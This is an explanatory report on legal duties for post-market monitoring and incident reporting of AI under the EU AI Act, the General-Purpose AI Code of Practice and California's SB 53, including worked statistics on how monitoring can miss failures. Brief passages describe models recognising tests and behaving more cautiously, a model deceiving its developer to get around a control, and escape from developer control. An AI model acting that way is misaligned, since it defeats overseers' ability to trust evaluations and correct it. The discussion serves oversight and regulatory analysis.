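# Legal mandates for post-market monitoring and incident reporting of AI systems

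## Which rules apply and which pre-release claims they could check

Post-market monitoring is a developer's planned collection and review of evidence about an AI system or model after it goes on the market. Incident reporting is the narrower duty to tell a public authority about a particular harmful or dangerous event, usually within days. Makers of medicines and medical devices have had both duties for decades. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies versions of both to AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires incident reports and certain disclosures, but no general monitoring.

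By the time either duty starts, the developer has normally tested its product. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have measured how often the ranking agrees with experienced recruiters. A company about to release a large language model will have tested it on hacking or biology tasks to see how much dangerous help it could give. Developers use these tests to make pre-release claims, which are statements about performance or risk that later use could contradict. For example, a developer might claim that the ranking is right 92% of the time, or that the risk of the model helping a terrorist is acceptable.

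Evaluation, monitoring and incident reporting provide different evidence. An evaluation shows how a system behaved on cases the developer chose. Good monitoring covers ordinary use, including successes, so it can give a failure rate. An incident report describes one event. Ten reports could come from a thousand uses or a billion, so reports alone can't give a failure rate.

In principle, then, evidence from use could show that a pre-release claim was wrong, but it is less clear whether the evidence these laws produce could do so. California's plan, at least, included checking companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get the power to verify what the companies say. The report adds that California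 still needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

### Who must comply, and since when

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop a system or model and put it on the EU market. These duties apply wherever the provider is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Deployers, who use a system in their own work, have separate duties.

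The Act's strictest product rules cover high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including education and law enforcement, and the uses within each that count as high-risk, such as recruitment software and credit scoring. AI can also be high-risk when it is a product covered by the existing laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. These products include medical devices, toys and lifts.

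The Act covers models in a separate chapter. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that a model is a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to count as a system. A company that builds a hiring assistant on its own language model can therefore face the duties for both models and systems.

Article 55 adds safety duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the law calls models "with systemic risk". The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can exempt a model above it or include one below it. A developer can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. According to METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, the signatories include OpenAI,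 Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance by other adequate means.

SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue in the previous calendar year also exceeded $500 million.

The dates in the table reflect the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026.

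| Rules | Who must comply | Who receives the evidence | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 72 and 73) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The provider gathers the monitoring data. Reports of serious incidents go to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) or, for some systems, to the AI Office | On paper, 2 August 2026. In practice, 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
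| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, normally those above 10^25 training operations | The AI Office | 2 August 2025. Models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has had the power to fine since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 training operations; for most duties, only those with revenue above $500 million | The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) for incidents and for summaries of risk from internal use; the public for transparency reports | 1 January 2026 |

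California's statute fixes the compute threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, so it does not require a transparency report for a new model trained with fewer, however capable the model is. The AI Office could still bring such a model under its own rules.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Both use California's thresholds but, according to METR, allow 72 hours for most incident reports, compared with California's 15 days. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. METR reads the statute as limiting this audit to whether the developer followed the required procedures, so a developer could pass even if its claim about the model was false.

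### Whether the high-risk duties have any effect yet

The table has two kinds of date for high-risk systems because the Omnibus deferred only some of the rules that apply to them. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. The Omnibus deferred that date for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements they must meet and the main obligations of providers and deployers. It did not change the date for the duties to monitor (Article 72) and to report serious incidents (Article 73), which are in Chapter IX. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a client note from the law firm White & Case, also describes the deferral as limited to Chapter III.

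For a provider of hiring software, the duty to monitor the product very probably did not begin in August 2026. Both articles apply to high-risk AI systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk, Article 6, is in the postponed part. The consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 72* also requires that monitoring let the provider evaluate whether the system continues to comply with Section 2 of Chapter III, which is postponed too, so no system has to comply with it until December 2027.

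The sensible reading is that Articles 72 and 73 have no practical effect before 2 December 2027, although no provision states this explicitly. Article 73 does not depend on Section 2 in the way described above, so someone could still argue that a serious incident with hiring software is reportable today. Article 111(2), as amended, rules out most of that argument. It applies the Act to high-risk systems that reached the market before Chapter III's start date, as every system now on sale did, only if their design changes significantly on or after that date.

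Some products will remain exempt even after the delay ends. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that the exemption applies to a system's type and model, rather than to each copy. Once one unit has lawfully gone on the market, the provider can keep selling identical ones with no added obligations. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned could therefore stay outside the monitoring duty permanently. If the tool is intended for use by public authorities, however, the provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. Most AI software changes too often for providers to safely rely on this exemption, though a lot will depend on what regulators count as a significant change.

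Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists only five member states (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) as having notified a contact point in final form by the summer of 2026, a year after the deadline for designating authorities. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves providers three months to use them. The new dates apply even if the standards are not ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension.

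The Omnibus also redirects some serious-incident reports to the AI Office, which will pass the information to the national authority. This applies where one company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, with exceptions including Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. It may be one of the more useful amendments for checking claims, because one office will hold both the provider's safety case for the model and the incident reports from the provider's products. Machinery leaves the scheme, but the Commission must add matching monitoring and reporting rules to the separate machinery regulation by 2 August 2028.

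### The claims that use could contradict

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Of all the claims these laws require, this is the easiest to check, since monitoring can in principle measure accuracy after release and compare it with the declared figure. But it is hard to find out which outputs were right. When hiring software rejects an applicant, for example, nobody learns how well that person would have done the job.

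Before putting a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market, a signatory to the Code of Practice sends the AI Office a Model Report. According to METR, the report describes the model's architecture and capabilities, documents how the signatory identified, analysed and mitigated the risks, and gives the signatory's argument that those risks are acceptable. This argument is the pre-release claim to check. The risks it covers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

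The judgement that a model's risk is acceptable is inferred rather than measured, from premises such as "the model cannot carry out this kind of attack" or "the safeguards stop users from getting it to". Use can disprove such a premise, and one confirmed case is enough to disprove a flat "cannot". The overall risk may still be acceptable, because the provider may have other safeguards or may have left a margin for error. The AI Office would have to review the argument to see which parts still hold.

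In California, a large frontier developer that releases a new or substantially updated frontier model must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if it could leave more than 50 people dead or injured, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through such things as weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control.

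This claim is the hardest to contradict, partly because a summary can leave out the premises that real-world use would test, and partly because catastrophes are so rare. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand, but the true figure is twenty times higher, at one in fifty. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999^10, or about 99%, under the developer's estimate and 0.98^10, or about 82%, under the true figure, so that outcome is likely either way. A useful check has to come from less serious events that bear on the same reasoning, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around a control, which SB 53 also makes reportable.

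Whether someone can check a claim also depends on whether they can read it. Deployers see the declared accuracy, and anyone can read a California transparency report. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the signatory has to publish a summary only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. An outside researcher could therefore find good evidence against a claim in a Model Report without knowing the claim existed.

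### Why a sound test can fail in use

A claim can turn out to be wrong even though the developer tested carefully and reported the result honestly. The most common reason is distribution shift, which means that the users and tasks in practice differ from those in the test. Suppose the hiring software ranks 95% of applicants correctly for office jobs and 75% for manual jobs. If 85% of the test cases were office jobs, the developer will measure and declare an accuracy of 92%. A customer whose vacancies are half manual will get 85% from the same software. General-purpose models are more prone to distribution shift than hiring tools, because their users keep finding tasks that no tester thought of.

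The product can also change after the test. A provider may update the model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools, so a model that could only answer questions during testing may later be able to send email or run code. For general-purpose models, the European Commission treats autonomy and access to tools as factors that may determine whether a model counts as having systemic risk. For high-risk systems, a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. Smaller changes may not require one, but after enough of them the declared accuracy no longer describes the product on sale.

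The last reason, which is specific to capable models, is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as fictional company names or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model that detects these clues may act more cautiously than it would with real users, so the developer's results would overstate its usual caution. Running more tests of the same kind does not help, because they contain similar clues. Records of real use are better for finding this difference, although a model can also mistake real use for a test.

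## Monitoring a high-risk AI system in the EU

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to study how the system performs in real use. The provider must write a monitoring plan, collect and analyse data, and judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Other articles govern the logs, the deployers' role in monitoring, the accuracy figure the provider must declare, and what happens when the system does not meet the requirements.

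The duty very probably has no practical effect before December 2027, so no provider has had to do any of this yet and there are no monitoring results to examine. But the text is settled enough to work out whether a provider that followed it faithfully would notice that its own claim was wrong.

### Writing the plan

The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation that a provider prepares to show that its system complies. Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so a company that sells exam-marking software can have a simpler plan than one that makes surgical robots.

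The Act defines a monitoring system by its purpose, which is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 72(2), in the European Commission's consolidated text, also requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system continues to comply. A provider that only watched for complaints could meet the definition, but it would hardly be collecting data actively, and it might never learn whether its declared accuracy was right.

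*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) found little else in the Act about the plan, only a statement of its scope and some general recommendations on governance. The first version of Article 72(3) required the Commission to adopt an implementing act, which is a binding EU measure, by 2 February 2026, with a template and a list of the elements that every plan must include. The Digital Omnibus replaced that requirement with a duty to publish guidance containing a template by 2 September 2027. A recital reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the template as voluntary, so a provider can write a different plan as long as it satisfies Article 72.

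Researchers have started to suggest what a monitoring plan should cover. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives providers guiding questions about how the plan detects data drift (a change over time in the cases the system receives), declining performance or new risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Other questions cover how the results reach the people who manage risk, what triggers a correction, and how the provider uses feedback from deployers and users. The questions are sensible, but a provider could answer all of them without committing to any specific numbers.

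A monitoring plan would need numbers to test a provider's claim. For example, the provider of the hiring software with a declared accuracy of 92% might plan to draw 500 applications at random every quarter, have experienced recruiters rank them without seeing the software's ranking, and investigate if agreement between the two rankings fell below 90%. Article 72 allows a plan like this, but it also seems to allow a much vaguer one.

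Makers of medical devices and certain other products can add the AI Act's elements to the monitoring plans they already keep under product law, if this gives equivalent protection. Banks and insurers that provide high-risk systems for purposes such as credit scoring have the same option.

### Collecting data from logs and deployers

Most of the data for monitoring will come from logs, the records a system makes automatically as it runs. Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be technically able to log events relevant to post-market monitoring. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows. These systems, which can pick out a face in CCTV footage, must be able to record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.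 The Act has no such list for systems used in hiring, credit or education.

The Commission's standardisation request, the formal order that tells Europe's standards bodies what to write, does not list the required log contents either. The Act and the request refer to each other, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) found that the relevant passage of the request is 32 words long and consists entirely of references to other texts.

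CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), may settle the matter. Its table of contents lists a short clause on events for post-market monitoring and another on events that help deployers monitor the system. The draft was open for public comment until 20 August 2026, so the final version may differ.

Even a complete log records what the system did, but usually can't show whether the system was right. Hiring software, for example, might log each application, its score and the software version that produced the score. To measure accuracy, the provider has to match those scores with later information about the applicants, which the employer holds.

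The match also has to happen while the log still exists. Providers must keep logs for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is too short for some uses. A borrower may default two years after a bank's software approved the loan, and by then the record of the approval could be gone. Both articles also require a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which arguably means a lender should keep its logs much longer, but neither sets a figure above six months.

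Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If customers run the software on their own servers, the provider may hold no logs and will depend on what the customers choose to send. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers", but it gives the provider no right to demand any. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and to inform the provider "where relevant", which busy staff at a hospital or recruitment agency would have to judge.

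Providers have some influence here, because Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the instructions for use, which the provider writes. Those instructions must already describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A provider could add that deployers should record the final decision in each case and send back monthly totals, and could put the same terms in its sales contract. This is probably the most useful step a provider can take before December 2027, since renegotiating with hundreds of existing customers is much harder.

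Deployers may not be able to supply the data. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-market companies have policies on how long to keep records but often lack proof that the policies cover the particular AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A bank could also meet its monitoring duty as a deployer without producing any data that its software supplier can use, because the Act treats that duty as fulfilled if the bank follows the governance rules in financial services law.

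Article 72 also lets the provider collect data from "other sources" besides its customers. It doesn't name these sources, but they could include complaints, academic research and the provider's own tests. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, and Recital 155 extends this to other devices and software. For instance, software that ranks job applicants may receive its data from a separate program that extracts text from CVs. If an update to that program makes it drop the last page of long CVs, the ranking will get worse even though the ranking software hasn't changed.

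### Comparing the data with the declared accuracy

The provider then has to judge whether the system still meets the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It can check some of these without data from hospitals, such as whether its technical documentation is up to date.

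Risk management depends on evidence from the system's use. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to evaluate further risks using monitoring data, and to make sure that it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider makes that judgement before release, and new evidence can undermine it. But the Act doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk, so a provider that discovers a new problem can often argue that the remaining risk is still low enough.

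Declared accuracy is the most directly testable claim in any of the three regimes, because the provider can measure the same quantity again in use and compare the two numbers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that high-risk systems are the only category with a direct legal duty of accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to give the level of accuracy, including its metrics, against which the provider tested the system "and which can be expected". The quoted words make the declared figure a prediction about use as well as a test result, so a provider whose system falls short of a declared 90% in use cannot defend the figure merely as a true report of a laboratory test.

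A provider can still make the claim harder to test, for example through its choice of metric. Suppose that 5% of the people a system examines have a disease. A system that never detects the disease would be right 95% of the time, so its "95% accuracy" would be true but useless. Its sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of true cases it detects, would be 0%. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare "the relevant accuracy metrics" but doesn't list them, and it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining one.

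Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. If the provider of the hiring software has warned that accuracy is lower for manual jobs, a customer with many manual vacancies who gets 85% instead of the claimed 92% has not disproved the claim. A specific warning like this is useful to customers, but a vague one, such as "results may vary with the quality of the data", could excuse almost any result. Article 13 requires figures for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", so a good average can hide poor performance for women or older applicants.

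If a system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to bring it back into conformity immediately, or else to withdraw or recall it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. A wrong accuracy figure seems to need correction, because Article 13 requires instructions to be correct and Article 15 requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

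The cheapest correction may be to change the declared performance. A provider that declared 90% and measured 84% could improve the software, or it could try to issue new instructions that declare 84%, if it can argue that this level is still appropriate and that the system has performed consistently. Customers would at least learn the true figure, although those who bought the software because of the old one might not be satisfied.

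### A 90% claim and the cases nobody finds

The comparison is simple only if the provider knows which outputs were wrong. For example, a company might sell software for finding lung cancer on chest scans and declare that it catches 90% of cases. After a year of use, the company might have data on 400 patients who had lung cancer, of whom the software flagged 336, or 84%.

Some of the shortfall could be due to chance, so the company calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The interval runs from about 80% to 88%, which excludes the declared 90%, so the claim fails. A smaller sample might have been inconclusive. If the software had caught 84 of 100 cases, the interval would have run from about 77% to 91%, and the company could reasonably have maintained its claim.

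This calculation assumes that the company knows about all 64 patients whose cancer the software missed, but in practice it probably wouldn't. When the software flags a scan, doctors order more tests and confirm the cancer, whereas a patient whose scan is cleared may simply go home. Suppose that only 16 of the 64 come back with symptoms and reach the company's data, while the other 48 have moved away, gone to another hospital or not yet received a diagnosis. The company would then know of 352 cancers, of which its software caught 336. The detection rate would appear to be 95%, with an interval of about 93% to 98%, and the company's false claim would appear too low.

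The detection rate is the share of real events that monitoring catches, and for the missed cancers it is only one in four. The table shows how the result depends on the detection rate. Every row assumes the same software, with a true catch rate of 84%.

| Missed cancers that come to light | Cancers the company knows about | Apparent catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 of 64 | 400 | 84% | 80–88% |
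| 48 of 64 | 384 | 87.5% | 84–91% |
| 37 of 64 | 373 | 90% | 87–93% |
| 16 of 64 | 352 | 95% | 93–98% |

If the true catch rate is s and the company finds a fraction d of the misses, the apparent catch rate is s / (s + d(1 − s)), provided that every correct flag is confirmed. With s = 0.84, the apparent rate drops below 90% only if the company finds more than 58% of the misses. For the whole interval to fall below 90%, the company has to find roughly four in five.

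Collecting more data of the same kind would make the company more confident in the wrong figure. With ten times as many patients and the same detection rate, the apparent figure would still be 95%, but the interval would shrink to about 95–96%.

The remedy is to check some of the scans that the software cleared, which can be expensive. Suppose the 400 cancers were among 20,000 scans, and the software cleared 18,000 of them. The 64 misses would then be about one in every 280 cleared scans, so a radiologist who rechecked 1,000 at random would expect to find three or four, too few for a good estimate. Checking is much cheaper where a second radiologist reads every scan anyway, or where the hospital can compare its records with a cancer registry a few years later. Article 72 allows all of these methods but doesn't specifically require any of them.

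Hiring software is harder still to check, because no one finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. An employer could interview some low-ranked applicants at random, but few employers will do that to improve a supplier's statistics. If the provider retrains the software on the records of people hired with its help, the training data will also omit the good applicants it ranked too low. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of such feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape future inputs.

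### What the law leaves to the provider

Article 72 doesn't specify which metric a provider must monitor, how many cases it must examine or how often, and it doesn't require the provider to estimate how many failures it has missed. For testing before release, Article 9(8) requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider has to decide in advance what would count as a pass. Article 72 doesn't require the provider to define in advance what monitoring result would count as a failure, so the provider can look for reasons to accept a result after seeing it.

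No outsider has to check the results either. Article 72 leaves the evaluation to the provider, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, and doesn't require it to publish the results or send them routinely to an authority. A market surveillance authority can request them, and providers must hand over information on request, including access to logs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that authorities can also obtain documentation and the data used for training and testing. They can see source code only after other means have failed or proved insufficient. These powers are strong when an authority already suspects a problem, but less useful when it has no reason to ask, such as when the provider's own figures show 95%.

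Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) maps the standards that the European standards bodies are writing, with separate documents for risk management, logging, cybersecurity, and accuracy and robustness. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first to receive official recognition. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Commission has published a reference to EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal, so authorities will presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with Article 17, which requires a quality management system.

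That helps only partly with monitoring. The quality management system has to cover post-market monitoring, and the contents list of CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *prEN 18286*, shows a clause of about two pages on this, followed by clauses on serious incidents and nonconformities. But the presumption concerns the company's management system, so a provider could follow EN 18286 carefully, with a named person in charge of monitoring and a procedure for every step, and still measure accuracy from the cancers that happen to be discovered.

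The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, matters more for checking claims. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists several documents that would support it, including one on assessing systems that sort cases into categories. If these documents set out how to measure accuracy after release as well as before it, they could supply much of what Article 72 omits. Providers will remain free to comply in other ways, since harmonised standards are voluntary.

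### Privacy law and the police exemption

Most of the data needed to test an accuracy claim is personal. Linking a scan to a later diagnosis, or a job application to a performance review, means processing information about identifiable people, often for a purpose they didn't expect when they supplied it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies. The retention duties in Articles 19 and 26 apply unless data protection law provides otherwise, so in some cases privacy law could require a company to delete logs before the six months are over.

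The Omnibus eased one part of the problem. Checking whether hiring software works worse for applicants of a particular ethnic origin requires knowing applicants' ethnic origin, which the GDPR specially protects. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, who are more likely to have the data. It doesn't require them to collect the data or share it with the provider, and it covers only bias, not accuracy in general. The Commission has promised guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. These could matter more than the monitoring template to providers deciding whether they may ask hospitals for patients' outcomes.

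Neither the provider's monitoring duty nor the deployer's duty to monitor and inform covers the "sensitive operational data" of law enforcement authorities. The Act defines this as data that relates to preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes and could jeopardise criminal proceedings if disclosed. The exemption is sensible, because a software company shouldn't be able to learn who is under investigation. It doesn't cover all police data, and total counts of searches and mistaken matches might well fall outside it. But a provider of face recognition software may never see the individual cases in which its product matched the wrong person. Face recognition is also the only kind of system for which the Act specifies what the logs must be able to contain.

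Authorities have access to more information than the provider does. When police use AI to identify people in recorded footage, they must document each use in the case file and, on request, give that documentation to the market surveillance and data protection authorities, excluding sensitive operational data. They must also send those authorities annual reports, which may combine several deployments. An authority could in principle compare these records with the provider's declared accuracy, but the Act doesn't specifically require this comparison or require the reports to state how many matches were wrong.

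### The case for flexible duties

Industry groups wanted the law to leave these choices open. *Digital simplification package* (2025), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that a uniform template would stop providers from designing plans suited to their systems and risks. It added that companies have little say in how the Commission drafts implementing acts, so the result might not be workable. The Commission largely accepted the first point. Its November 2025 proposal to the European Parliament and Council listed "more flexibility in the post-market monitoring" among the benefits of the Omnibus. The Commission estimated that the Omnibus as a whole could save €297 million to €433 million, but did no formal impact assessment because it regarded the changes as technical.

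The argument for flexibility has some merit. A cancer detector may process thousands of scans a week and get confirmed diagnoses for many of them, while a tool that helps a small college decide whom to admit may handle 200 applications a year. If both had to report a catch rate every quarter, the detector's figure would be useful, but the admissions tool's would be mostly noise. Fixed metrics can also lead providers to tune their products to the metric and neglect everything else. And a small company that has to spend money filling in an unsuitable form has less left to check the cases its system cleared.

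This argument supports letting providers choose their methods, but it doesn't explain why they should be allowed to omit basic facts about their results. Any provider could state how many times customers used the system, how many outputs it checked, how it chose them, and what it found on the metric it had declared. A provider that can't observe outcomes could say so and explain what it measures instead. The college's supplier would have little to report, so its customers and regulators would know that the declared accuracy had never been seriously tested. In the cancer example, these facts would show that the company had looked for missed cases only among patients who came back, so a regulator would have reason to doubt the 95%.

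The Commission can still ask for these facts in the guidance due in September 2027. Because the template is voluntary, careful providers are the most likely to follow it, and they would probably have collected good data anyway. A provider with a doubtful claim has more reason to write its own plan.

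## Monitoring a general-purpose model under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's safety duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models already apply, unlike the duty to monitor high-risk systems. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, these developers must evaluate their models, including by testing them against deliberate attacks. They must assess and mitigate the systemic risks that could come from developing a model, putting it on the market or using it. They must also track and report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks and theft.

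Article 55 doesn't mention post-market monitoring. A provider can hardly assess the risks of a model's use without finding out how people use it, but the article doesn't specify how much the provider has to find out. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice gives the details. Its full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments divided into measures, and Measure 3.5 covers monitoring.

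Fines apply to breaches of the Act, not the voluntary Code, but a signatory that skips a step the Code requires will have to explain why.

### What Measure 3.5 requires

A signatory's Model Report explains why it considered a systemic risk acceptable. The signatory must gather information that helps it judge whether the risk could be unacceptable after all and whether the report needs updating. This is a better starting point than Article 72 because it directs the company to look for evidence against its own claim.

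Monitoring should also improve the signatory's forecasts, though the Code requires only "best efforts" to use it for this purpose. Each signatory defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. If users are already getting a model to do most of what the next tier describes, the forecast date is probably too late.

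The information must concern the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Capabilities are what the model can do, and propensities are what it tends to do. Affordances are what its surroundings let it do, such as the tools a customer has connected, and effects are what happens in the world as a result. Real use is most informative about affordances and effects, because a developer can't fully reproduce either in a laboratory. But a signatory could argue that "and/or" lets it concentrate on capabilities, which it could measure by repeating its old tests.

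A signatory that sells products built on its own model, such as chatbots or coding assistants, must monitor the model inside those products.

| Part of Measure 3.5 | Status for a signatory |
|---|---|
| Gather evidence on whether a systemic risk could be unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update | Required |
| Gather evidence for forecasts of when models will reach a higher risk tier | Best efforts |
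| Monitor the model inside the signatory's own products | Required |
| Use the eleven listed methods, such as bug bounties and log analysis | Examples, which the signatory must take into account |
| Give independent external evaluators access, and publish criteria for choosing them | Required, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" |

### The eleven example methods

Several of the methods rely on people to provide information. A signatory can collect user feedback, open anonymous reporting channels, provide incident forms, hold regular discussions with affected groups, or pay outsiders who find flaws (bug bounties).

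One successful bounty submission could refute a claim that nobody can get past the safeguards on biological weapons. These methods are much worse at measuring how often something happens, since the number of bounty reports depends on the size of the prize and how many people are trying to win it. Ordinary feedback is especially weak evidence about misuse, because a criminal who has just received working attack code has no reason to complain.

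The Code also suggests looking outside the company, by watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use. It further suggests community-run evaluations and support for independent research. If someone explains on a forum how to bypass a model's safeguards, the developer may find out within hours. Malware is harder to interpret, because code rarely shows which model, if any, helped to write it.

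The remaining methods use information that mainly the developer has. The developer can record breaches of its usage rules and the resulting incidents. It can read hidden chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and that users may never see. It can also analyse logs while protecting privacy, for example by having software sort conversations into categories and showing staff only the totals.

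Log analysis is the most useful of the eleven methods for checking a claim about frequency, because it can measure exposure, the amount of use in which an event could have occurred. It can still miss cases, because the software that sorts conversations can overlook harmful ones, much as the cancer detector's maker never learned of most of the detector's misses.

Like Article 72, the Code sets no minimum number of cases to examine and no method for estimating how many problems go undetected. But it requires "appropriate" monitoring, and its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose. A company with a hundred million users and only a feedback form would struggle to meet that standard. A signatory must also keep track of its key risk assessment decisions so that it can show them to the AI Office on request.

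Some of the outward-looking work becomes compulsory for serious incidents. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and downstream companies about any direct channels for reporting an incident. According to a recital, companies have to start keeping records beforehand because the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost by the time they learn of an incident.

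### Access for outside evaluators

Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to let outsiders test the model after release. They must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version on the market, and to its chains of thought where available. They must also provide access to the version with the fewest safeguards, often a "helpful-only" model that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

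Each kind of access helps evaluators check a different part of the safety case. If a Model Report argues that the model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, an evaluator needs the version without refusals, because refusals can hide what the model could otherwise provide. If the argument depends on filters, the evaluator needs the version the public uses. Chains of thought can reveal evaluation awareness, for instance when a model writes that a scenario looks like a test and then behaves well.

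To protect evaluators, the Code allows a signatory to use their results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and bars it from training its models on the test data without express permission. The signatory may not take legal or technical action against evaluators in retaliation, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure policy, which can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

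This makes external evaluators the most likely source of public evidence against a claim in a Model Report. But Measure 3.5 gives them access to the model with no right to see its usage logs, so they can show that a model can do something its developer ruled out, but not how many users have already done it.

There also have to be enough independent evaluators. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of those qualified to assess frontier models as small. The Code requires that evaluators have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, which excludes some of the people who know most about these models. A separate rule requires external evaluators to take part in the full risk assessment before a release. A signatory that searches early but finds none may go ahead without them if it takes the extra uncertainty into account.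 Measure 3.5 has no such exception, but it also doesn't define an adequate number of evaluators.

### When a signatory must update its Model Report

Measure 7.2 contains the most promising rule for checking claims. Before release, a signatory must explain in its Model Report why it considers the risks acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Article 72 doesn't require providers of high-risk systems to list such conditions.

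For example, a signatory might argue that a model's cyber risk is acceptable because only experts could use it to break into a well-defended company. The condition that would undermine this argument is a confirmed case of a novice doing so. If monitoring found such a case, the signatory could not easily dismiss it. But the signatory chooses the conditions, and it would be much harder to hold it to a vague condition such as "a significant change in the threat landscape".

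Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". Examples of such grounds are one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change in the model (such as further training or new tools), and a material change in how people use it or build it into products.

Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for an update, including those that involve a similar model. A near miss is when a serious incident could have happened but didn't. For example, if a competitor's model with much the same abilities nearly shuts down a power grid, a signatory has grounds for an update even though its own model was not involved.

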